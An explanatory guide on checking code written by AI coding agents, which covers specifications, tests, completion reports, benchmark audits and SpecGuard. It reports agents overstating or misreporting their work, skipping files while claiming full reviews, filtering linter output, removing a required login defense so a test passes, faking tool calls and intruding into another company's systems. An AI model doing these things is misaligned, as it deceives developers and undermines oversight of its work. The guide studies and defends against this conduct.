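# Checking that software written by AI agents meets its specification

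## What it means for a feature to work

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code) that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it reports that the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Long before agents existed, software engineers wrote tests, read each other's changes and tried the product out to check that a program did what somebody had asked for. They still do, but a person can now give an agent a request of a few sentences and get back several hundred lines of code that no human has read.

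A company might ask an agent to build a password reset for its website. A user who has forgotten their password should receive an emailed link that works once and expires after 30 minutes. The reset involves a web page, a database, a clock and a mail service, so even this familiar, seemingly trivial feature can fail in many places.

### From a request to merged code

The agent works inside a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions and determines when to accept its work. The model can open or change a file only by writing a command for the harness to run. The harness adds the result to the text the model receives, and the model writes the next command. For the password reset, the agent might search the code for the login page and the table of users, create a table for reset links, write the function that makes a link, build the page where the user picks a new password,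 and run some checks.

SE-ML's *Verification-First Engineering*, an online guide to working with agents, lists those checks in order of how much effort they take to run. First, a parser confirms that the text is valid code. Next, a linter flags suspicious or untidy constructions, and then the tests run. If any check fails, the agent edits the code and tries again. Once every check passes, the agent writes a completion report, its own account of what it did and what now works, and stops.

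The agent also settles questions that the request left open. For example, the request doesn't specify whether an older link still works after the user asks for another, and an agent can pick an answer without mentioning it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts agents with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions by applying fixed rules to a complete text. An agent has to infer what an incomplete text meant, and it may also modify its own tests.

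The specification is the statement of what the software must do, and it can be anything from a one-line request to a formal document. Here it is the sentence about the emailed reset link, which works once and expires after 30 minutes. A test is a small program that runs part of the software in a chosen situation and compares the result with the expected one. One test for the reset might create a link, move the clock forward 31 minutes, open the link and check that the software refuses it. Engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever determines whether an output is right. In this test the oracle comes from the specification, but it could also come from an older version of the program, from a person looking at the screen or, much less usefully, from the new code itself.

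Before finished code goes into the product, the agent or the person running it normally opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase. Maintainers review the request and then merge it into the main version of the project or send it back. A pull request usually triggers continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of changes before a project accepts them (Kumari, *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*). In code review, another developer reads the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and approves the change or asks for revisions. The traditional rationale for code review, as *The End of Code Review* (2026) summarizes it, assumes that one human writes the code and another checks it independently.

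### Four claims that all sound like "it's done"

People can make four different claims about a feature at this point:

1. The code exists.
2. The tests pass.
3. A reviewer accepted it.
4. The feature works for its user.

For the password reset, the last claim means that someone who has forgotten a password can request a link, receive it, use it once within half an hour and log in, all in the running product. Even if all the other claims are true, this can still fail. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, on Salesforce's engineering blog, Pandey imagines a large pull request that builds, passes every test, gets through review without major issues and goes into the product. The team later discovers that the agent misread an ambiguous requirement near the start. Everything after that, including the tests, was consistent with the misreading.

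A failure can be much cruder than that. The agent might write a function named `sendResetEmail`, with tidy comments, that records "email sent" in a log file but sends nothing. This is a stub, code that stands in for a feature without doing its work. Anyone who looks for the function will find it, but the user will never receive the email.

Passing tests are stronger evidence, because at least something has run. But suppose the agent stores the link's lifetime as 30, and the library that enforces the limit counts in seconds. The agent then writes a test that the stored lifetime equals 30. The test passes, but every link expires 30 seconds after the product creates it, quite possibly before the email arrives. The agent took the test's oracle from the code. SE-ML calls this sycophantic testing, and recommends checking whether each agent-written test validates the requirement or just confirms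 what the code currently does. The usual order of work makes this problem more likely. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and the tests arrive along with the code.

A careful reviewer might catch the confusion of seconds and minutes, but a fault outside the diff is harder to catch. Say the agent gets the lifetime right but stores its links in an existing table of temporary codes, which a job set up years earlier empties every five minutes. Every line in the pull request is correct, and the reviewer approves it after reading them all. But no link lasts longer than five minutes, and a user who opens the email after that is locked out.

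The share of pull requests that maintainers merge is easy to count, but it doesn't measure whether the features work. GitHub found that in September 2026 maintainers merged 90% of pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. The figure for agents was 83% in February. These numbers, reported in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, suggest that maintainers now accept agents' work at least as readily as other work.

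### Verification and validation

Engineers check whether software works in two ways. They verify that it matches its specification, and they validate that the specification was what the user needed. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, made almost the same distinction in an interview with Bhatia, *We see more developers building and pushing way more projects*. He said the hard parts of building software have been deciding what to build and knowing whether you have built it correctly.

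The password reset can pass verification and fail validation. The specification requires the link to work once, and the agent builds it that way. But some company mail systems open every link in an incoming message to scan it for malware, which uses up the reset link before the employee clicks on it. The employee gets an error and cannot log in, even though every test that follows the specification passes. The fault is in the specification's sentence "the link works once", which should have been something like "the link can set a new password once".

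An agent with a good oracle can find and repair many verification failures without help, but it may need help with validation because the answer may not be in the code. Pandey describes agents at Salesforce that were building a control to let the designer of a mobile app disconnect a property from its data source. The agents needed to know whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text that was part of it. They could look up nearly everything else in the existing code, but this was a question about what the product should do, so it went to a person. The team chose to clear the whole value. That contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the specification and tests had to change before the work could continue.

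Developers seem to look beyond the tests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers who work with coding agents, 63% reported that they compare agents' code with the requirements when they review it, while 38% reported relying on automated tests or continuous integration. If these self-reports are accurate, the practice is sensible, but it is still verification. A reviewer who compares the code with the requirement "the link works once" will find that the two agree, even if the requirement is wrong.

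### What one passed check proves

A check can give a false pass, accepting software that does not meet the specification, as the test that compared 30 with 30 did. It can also give a false failure, rejecting software that does meet the specification. For example, a test that requires the words "This link has expired" would reject a correct page that reads "This link is no longer valid".

How far, then, should a pass change anyone's mind? Assume for the moment that the specification is right, so that a change which meets it also works. There are two ways to write the probability that a change both works and passes: P(pass | works) × P(works), or P(works | pass) × P(pass), where the bar means "given that". Setting the two equal and dividing by P(pass) gives Bayes' rule:

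P(works | pass) = P(pass | works) × P(works) / P(pass)

The denominator has to cover both routes to a pass, the deserved and the undeserved:

P(pass) = P(pass | works) × P(works) + P(pass | broken) × P(broken)

Some made-up numbers show what this means in practice. Suppose half of an agent's changes work, and the tests pass 95% of the working changes and 30% of the broken ones. Out of 1,000 changes:

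| | Working | Broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 475 | 150 | 625 |
| Tests fail | 25 | 350 | 375 |

Of the 625 changes that pass, 475 work, so a pass raises the probability that a change works from 50% to 76%. Almost one in four passing changes is still broken. A failure is stronger evidence in this example, because only 25 of the 375 failing changes work, or about 7%.

Nearly all the possible improvement would come from passing fewer broken changes. If the tests passed every working change instead of 95% of them, a passing change would have a 77% chance of working instead of 76%. If they passed only 5% of broken changes instead of 30%, the chance would be 95%. It also depends heavily on how often the agent's changes work. If only 20% of them work, a change that passes the original tests has a 44% chance of working.

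Agents also retry, which the simple calculation ignores. Suppose an agent with a broken change gets three attempts at the tests, and each attempt includes an edit that fixes nothing but has an independent 30% chance of passing. The chance that the broken change passes at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and a change that passes is then only about 60% likely to be correct. This assumption is pessimistic, since many retries do fix the code, but it shows why passing tests are weaker evidence when the agent could keep editing until they passed.

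Adding another check helps if it makes different mistakes. Two checks with the original error rates and independent errors would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%. The increase is much smaller if both checks are based on the same misreading of the requirement, as the tests and the review are in Pandey's scenario.

### Why checking has become the scarce step

Agents now write a large share of new code, but estimates of that share vary. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, GitHub found that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an outside tracker that looks for agents' marks on public pull requests, found them on 21% of its sample at the end of October. Private projects and unmarked agent work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of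 contributions to the company's codebase in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company did not define a "contribution" and that the number comes from internal records that no third party has verified.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that review used to keep pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents, it argues, now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied work records from more than 700 software companies, and UA.News reports their main results in *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which the companies completed tasks and major features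 did not change by a statistically significant amount. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49%, and the share of requests in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled.

Companies chose when to adopt agents, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. But it fits what developers report in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, where 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate.

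## Why an agent's report that it has finished needs checking

A developer who cannot read every line an agent writes will often read its completion report instead. For the password reset, the report might read: "I've added the password reset. The link works once and expires after 30 minutes. All tests pass." The harness normally keeps a transcript of the agent's commands and their results, so anyone can compare these claims with what the agent did. Several research teams have made this comparison and found false claims in a large share of reports.

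Agents rely on these reports too. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a harness that splits long tasks into several sessions. When a session runs out of room, the agent writes a summary of its work, and the next session starts from that summary with an instruction not to redo completed work. If the summary wrongly lists the 30-minute limit as finished, the agent has a reason not to work on it in the next session.

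### The false claims that developers notice

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, using logs that the developers had made public. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded episodes that the log didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

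In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the status of its work. In one, a developer asked an agent that had already given a false report to recheck its task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was functionally complete, and said its review had covered the documentation, the code and "executable verification". The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column named `extra_ips`.

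The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so we can't infer from it what share of reports are false. Developers don't complain about false claims they never notice, and some fix the problem without complaining. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became rarer per message. But the growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, and misreporting makes up a larger share of their complaints, so the change in the mix of sessions may explain part of the growth.

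Agents seldom corrected themselves. The log showed a fix in 1,504 episodes of all kinds. The agent made the fix without prompting in 3% of these and after the developer objected in 91%.

### What agents get wrong in their reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They started from 1,221 examples of misreporting that Tang and colleagues had labelled, so the two studies are not independent. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the agent's records and sorted 339 of them into eleven subtypes. The counts below are theirs, and the examples are invented ones about the password reset.

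| Category | Subtype | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong quantity | 11 | "I added 14 tests", when there are 10 |
| | Wrong account of an action | 13 | "I added the link to the login page", when the agent only imported the code for it |
| | Wrong check result | 21 | "The linter found nothing", when the agent had filtered out its warnings |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source | 3 | "The limit comes from your settings file", when it comes from a code comment |
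| | Wrong object | 13 | "I fixed the reset page", when the agent edited the sign-up page |
| | Wrong version | 12 | "The fix is live", when the server still runs yesterday's code |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Incomplete work | 110 | "Every link now expires", when links requested from the mobile app don't |
| | Unhandled condition | 71 | "A link works only once", when two clicks at the same moment both work |
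| | Step taken as proof | 56 | "Users now get the email", when the agent only saw the mail function finish without an error |
| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | Unproven cause | 25 | "The mail service was blocking us", when the agent never isolated the cause |
| | Wrong technical rule | 17 | "The library counts in minutes", when it counts in seconds |

A claim can fall under more than one heading, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100.

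In some of the overstated successes, the agent had done real work that didn't fix the problem. One user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables and reported that the tables would now exist before other code needed them. But the routine discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment, so the user got the same errors after restarting the server. In another case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect.

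Yang and colleagues also measured how long it took to resolve a false claim after a user challenged it. It took an average of 4.3 further user turns, with a median of three, and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. The agent's time excludes the gap between its answer and the user's next message, so the user may have lost much more time.

These cases include only misreports that the user noticed and the agent admitted. A user can easily disprove a claim that a feature works by trying the feature, but a wrong explanation of why something broke may never come up again. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all misreporting than the 69.3% in these cases.

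### How many reports contain a false claim

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from the same collection of public logs and took at most one report from each, which gave them 435 reports of work. One author labeled each report by comparing it with the transcript that preceded it, and another author checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not just because a test was missing.

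They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Some claims could not be settled from the transcript, so the true share in this sample could be higher. The developers in the sample also chose to publish their logs, and companies with private code may see different rates.

The same team built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It receives the report and the transcript up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with its evidence. It uses the team's categories to decide what to look for. One agent's report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button instead.

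The headline result is a macro-F1 of 93.06%. F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged claims that were really unfaithful) with recall R (the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For unfaithful claims, precision was 90.93% and recall was 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%, so macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.06%. When GPT-6 Astra was not given the categories and was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, its macro-F1 was 80.42%. Most of the difference came from recall for unfaithful claims, which was 59.71%.

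The team measured these scores on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, using its own labels as the correct answers. The 93.06% figure therefore measures how well the detector agreed with the team's reading of the transcripts. Nobody reran the software to check the labels, and the team acknowledges that its labels and the detector may share errors. The detector also missed 13% of the claims the team had labelled unfaithful, so a report can contain unfaithful claims even when the detector finds none.

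### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this dependence on human judgment by picking a claim that a program can check. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks agents to review a set of files and then checks whether they opened every file. The five tasks include a security audit of a billing service, a decision on whether to release a payments service, and a review of 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers ran 12 models up to 100 times each, for a total of 1,140 runs.

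To measure coverage, they used a program that listed the lines in the files under review before the runs and kept those that appeared in only one file, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. During each run, the harness recorded everything the agent's tools returned to the model. The program then searched these results and counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared. Lines read by subagents, helper agents to which the main agent can hand part of the work, also counted, but a file's name in a directory listing did not.

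This standard is generous, because an agent that searched for the word "expires" and saw one line of the password reset code would get credit for the whole file. Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A separate model then compared the final report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review. The model judged each report eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them.

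The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a payments function that checked authorization only for the first account in a batch. The results were:

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

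Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if the agent skipped files and either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. By this definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other agents misled without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them.

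In runs where agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs where they touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses. Skipped reading explains much of the difference, since agents found 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

The researchers also compared runs in which they required six of the models to use subagents with runs in which they prohibited it. With subagents, the agents found 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. The share of incomplete reviews that had misleading reports also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. But because far fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

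These rates should not be applied to feature building. The researchers made the tasks large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. Also, nothing breaks when an agent skips a file in a review. An agent that builds a password reset runs code along the way, and an error message may show it that something is missing, although the missing database column shows that this doesn't always happen.

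### A false report is different from failed work

An agent that fails to finish the password reset can still write a good report: "The link expires after 30 minutes. I could not reach the mail server, so I don't know whether the email arrives." The feature isn't ready, but the developer knows what still needs checking. In OverclaimBench, the agents that admitted skipping files missed more defects than any other group, partly because many of their runs came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. But their users knew that the review was incomplete.

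An agent can do useful work and still report it falsely. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly created four new to-do items, raising the number pending from 6 to 10, but reported that the number had risen to 14. So the finding that 37.24% of reports contained an unfaithful claim doesn't mean that 37.24% of the features were broken. It also doesn't mean that the agents lied, because these studies compared claims with records and did not try to establish intent.

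In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents to meet written requirements. They tested the resulting agents on cases the coding agents hadn't seen, and separately checked the coding agents' final reports against their own records. The records contradicted the claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch, and in 3 of 19 reports on agents the coding agents were trying to improve. They contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

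That is about 15% of the reports, far below Yang and colleagues' 37%, but it covers only false claims of completion. The agents built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100, and 20 of the 50 scored zero. Most of the reports were consistent with what the builders had recorded, even though most of the software did not do what the requirements asked. Comparing a report with the transcript can catch unfounded claims, but not faults that never showed up in the transcript.

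### Why agents might overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work. Companies train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. An agent that has read 60 of 100 files needs many more steps to read the rest, but only one sentence to claim "I reviewed all 100 files." A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether that claim is true, and may prefer the confident report to one that admits a gap. If this happened over many attempts, the model would learn to make the false claim.

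It's also possible that no grader ever rewarded a false claim. If the training tasks were short, the agent may have finished everything it reported finishing, so it never learned to distinguish doing the work from saying it was done. False reports would then appear only on longer tasks. A stricter grader would help if false claims were earning rewards, but it would change little if the training tasks never gave the agent a reason to make one.

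Some indirect evidence suggests that graders are at fault. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. This evidently didn't solve the problem, since the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

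Nobody has tested the explanation directly on these agents. A good experiment would train two copies of a model with graders that differ only in whether they compare the report with the transcript, and then count the false claims each one makes. Smyth and colleagues leave such a test to future work. Tang and colleagues, who also suspect the reward signals, could not tell from the logs what caused about half of the misreporting they found.

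Some false claims may simply come from misreading, though this explanation is also untested. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, it sometimes restated the step correctly and then certified that it had checked the proof line by line. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and described the version it expected. An agent could misread the reset link's 30 seconds as 30 minutes in the same way.

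### What a usable report must attach

Whatever the cause, a developer can ask for reports that are easier to check. Each claim that something works should come with the command the agent ran, the output it got and the version of the code it ran the command on. For the password reset, part of such a report might read:

> To check expiry, I ran `npm test -- reset-expiry` on commit 8c41f2e; 6 tests passed and none failed. The tests used a simulated clock and a fake mail server. I have not sent an email through the real mail service.

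A commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. The last sentence matters as much as the rest because the developer can learn from it what nobody has checked yet.

If an agent's report includes the command it ran, the reader can see how much the check covered. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. If the report had included the command and described the stand-in, the user could have seen that the agent had not tried the plugin in the real program.

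When an agent cites a tool's output as evidence that its work is finished, that output should be complete, or at least unfiltered. An agent ran a linter, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line showed only that the linter had run, and it can appear even when the linter has found errors. A later check found a formatting error.

Identifying the version that was checked prevents a genuine result from being attributed to the wrong code. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an older commit, and the new version had not started.

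The harness should copy this evidence from its own log, stored where the agent can't edit it, because an agent can fake output as well as claims. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

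Yang and colleagues make similar recommendations, but they have not tested whether better reports lead developers to make better decisions. Such reports do let a developer who doubts a claim run the same command on the same commit and compare the output.

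## Settling what the software is supposed to do

A check compares software with a statement of what it should do, so a mistake in that statement carries over into the result. For example, a link may be required to expire after 30 minutes. A developer can rerun the command from an agent's report and confirm that six expiry tests pass on the stated commit. But if the tests start the 30 minutes at the wrong moment, they can all pass while the link expires at the wrong time.

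### Silent, ambiguous and contradictory specifications

The request for the password reset is ambiguous about when the 30 minutes start. Suppose a user asks for a link at 9:00, a slow mail server delivers it at 9:20, and the user opens it at 9:35. The link expired at 9:30 if the time runs from the user's request, but it works until 9:50 if the time runs from delivery. An agent could build either version and write tests for it that all pass.

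The request also doesn't specify whether asking for a second link cancels the first. An omission like this is harder to spot than an ambiguous phrase, because there is no wording on the page for a reader to question.

Someone who notices both problems might add two sentences: "Every link works for 30 minutes" and "A new request cancels earlier links". These sentences contradict each other. If the user asks for a link at 9:00 and another at 9:05, the first link must work at 9:10 according to one sentence and must not work according to the other. Any program the agent writes will violate at least one of them.

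A human colleague would probably ask about a gap in the specification. Coding agents often fill it with an assumption and carry on, according to Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. One developer they interviewed described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". Once the code exists, it's hard to tell which decisions the developer made and which the agent made.

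### Writing requirements that can be tested

Acceptance criteria are the conditions under which a person will accept the feature. A common way to write them is as concrete examples in three parts:

> **Given** a user who requested a reset link at 9:00,
> **when** the user opens the link at 9:31,
> **then** the site refuses it and offers to send a new one.

Each part corresponds to a piece of a test: the setup, the action and the expected result. Writing the example also forces someone to decide when the clock starts. But an example covers only one case, and this one doesn't specify what happens at exactly 9:30.

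A general rule covers more cases. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, provides a few sentence patterns for such rules, and *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) lists EARS sentences among the usual contents of specifications for coding agents. "When" introduces an event, "while" a continuing state, and "if ... then" something unwanted:

> **When** a user requests a reset link, the site **shall** cancel every earlier link for that account.
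>
> **If** a user opens a link more than 30 minutes after requesting it, **then** the site **shall** refuse the link.

The patterns make it harder to leave out the trigger or the response, but they still allow vague requirements such as "the site shall send the email quickly", which nobody can test until "quickly" is replaced with a number. Word choice can matter too. One team that Claudino and colleagues spoke to writes "must" in its instructions because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

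### Tools that put the specification first

In spec-driven development, developers and agents write a specification first, and the agent then writes code from it. GitHub's Spec Kit divides the work into four steps: Specify, Plan, Tasks and Implement. Amazon's Kiro keeps requirements, design and tasks in separate files. For the password reset, the requirements would cover when a link expires, the design would cover how the database stores it, and the task list would include jobs such as building the page where the user picks a new password.

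Spec-driven development has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories, almost all added since the start of 2025. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. The agent usually drafted the specification and the developer corrected it, and some developers discovered in the process that they hadn't decided what the software should do.

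This only works if a person reads the draft. Most of the tool users that Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only part of their specifications or had other agents review them. If nobody reads the part about a second reset request, the agent has still decided how to handle it, just in the specification before it writes the code. Templates don't solve this, since an agent can fill in every heading and still leave out an assumption.

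A specification also has to stay current if later checks will use it. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) classes both Kiro and Spec Kit as "spec-first" in practice, meaning that the specification guides the first version of the code and then falls out of use. It reports that Kiro's specifications disappear once the feature ships, but Agarwal and colleagues, who read the tools' documentation, report that Kiro keeps a living specification for each feature.

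### The measured effect of these tools

A good experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with and without Spec Kit or Kiro, then count the features that work. No available study has done this yet, so neither tool has an established effect.

Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications in 114 public projects on ten qualities, including completeness and consistency. In the top-scoring third of projects, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third had a median of 12.5 contributors and the bottom third had 3, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. Results for the density of bugs were mixed. Every project had a specification of some kind, so the study can't show what happens without one. Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as hypotheses for later work.

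Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, tested the effect of adding steps that check each document against the existing code. Across 128 runs on 32 features, a language model's ratings of the results rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale when these steps were added. The workflow included a specification with or without them, so the experiment did not measure the effect of having a specification. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit in three teams and presents it as a demonstration, not a controlled experiment.

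Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit was less convinced after months of use, writing, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

### When the tests demand something else

Whoever writes a test has to interpret the specification, even if it is clear. The test may then require something that the specification leaves open or rules out. OpenAI found many such tests when it audited two popular benchmarks for coding agents.

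SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. The model gets the text of a bug report or feature request and the code from before developers addressed it. The model's change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, including those from the developers' pull request. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they flagged. OpenAI's main finding is that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account also counts faulty problem descriptions in that figure.

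In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required solutions to match a detail of the original code. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. One description came from a single bug report, but the original pull request had fixed three bugs and its tests checked all of them. Another 5.1% had other faults.

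These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to have bad tests. If the other 362 problems had no faults, about 16% of the full set would be faulty.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes, so the problem was partly a test of memory.

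OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then also audited it. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks for closer study. Agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch incomplete work. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

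### SpecGuard: proving that the tests and the description conflict

A bad test lowers a model's score on a benchmark, but in a real project it may lead an agent to change good code so that the test passes. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows a case in which the task description asked for a particular login defense, but a corrupted test would fail if the code included it. The agent removed the defense and reported that all tests passed.

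SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before the coding agent starts. It uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In one task, the web framework Django had to print every year with four digits, and the researchers had corrupted a test so that it expected "001" for the year 1. SpecGuard handles the task in four steps:

1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behavior as a small Lean program. Here the program adds zeros until the year has four digits.
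2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to judge or repair them. The translation demands "001".
3. A third agent writes a connector, which feeds each test's input into the specification from step 1 and compares the output with what the test demands. The specification turns 1 into "0001", which doesn't match.
4. Lean checks a proof that the specification fails at least one of the translated tests.

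Because the specification fixes the output for each input, any program that follows it must fail the same test. In symbols, the proof establishes

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

or "there is no program f that satisfies both the specification and the tests". If the connector can't represent one of the tests, SpecGuard returns "inconclusive".

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. They also asked a model directly whether each task was consistent and took the majority of five answers.

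| Method | Conflict found | Conflict proved | Inconclusive | Wrongly cleared | False alarms on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 34.9% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Asking GPT-5.6 Sol directly | 60.2% | None | 0% | 39.8% | 2.3% |

Simply asking the same model found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms than SpecGuard did. But SpecGuard supplies proofs, and it wrongly clears far fewer tasks because it can return "inconclusive" instead of guessing. A developer who also held back the inconclusive tasks would catch about 92% of the conflicts but delay roughly 24% of the sound tasks.

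The proof covers only the Lean translations, and the original description and tests may mean something different. An expert checked 60 of the certified conflicts and judged 52 of the translations faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one bad certificate, the connector reported a failure without checking what the test required. The verdict was correct, but the same proof would have worked for any test.

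Gaps in the description also cause errors. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the corrupted test concerned behavior that the description didn't cover, so "inconclusive" was the right answer. SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol still certified a conflict in 32% of runs on these tasks, probably because the first agent had filled in the missing behavior itself.

The researchers also collected 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard found nine, proved eight of those, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on 12. It works best on rules that turn inputs into outputs, such as whether to accept a reset link given the times of the request and the click. It doesn't model side effects such as sending the email. It also takes the description as correct, so it wouldn't detect the error if the company had meant 30 hours.

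### When an accident becomes a requirement

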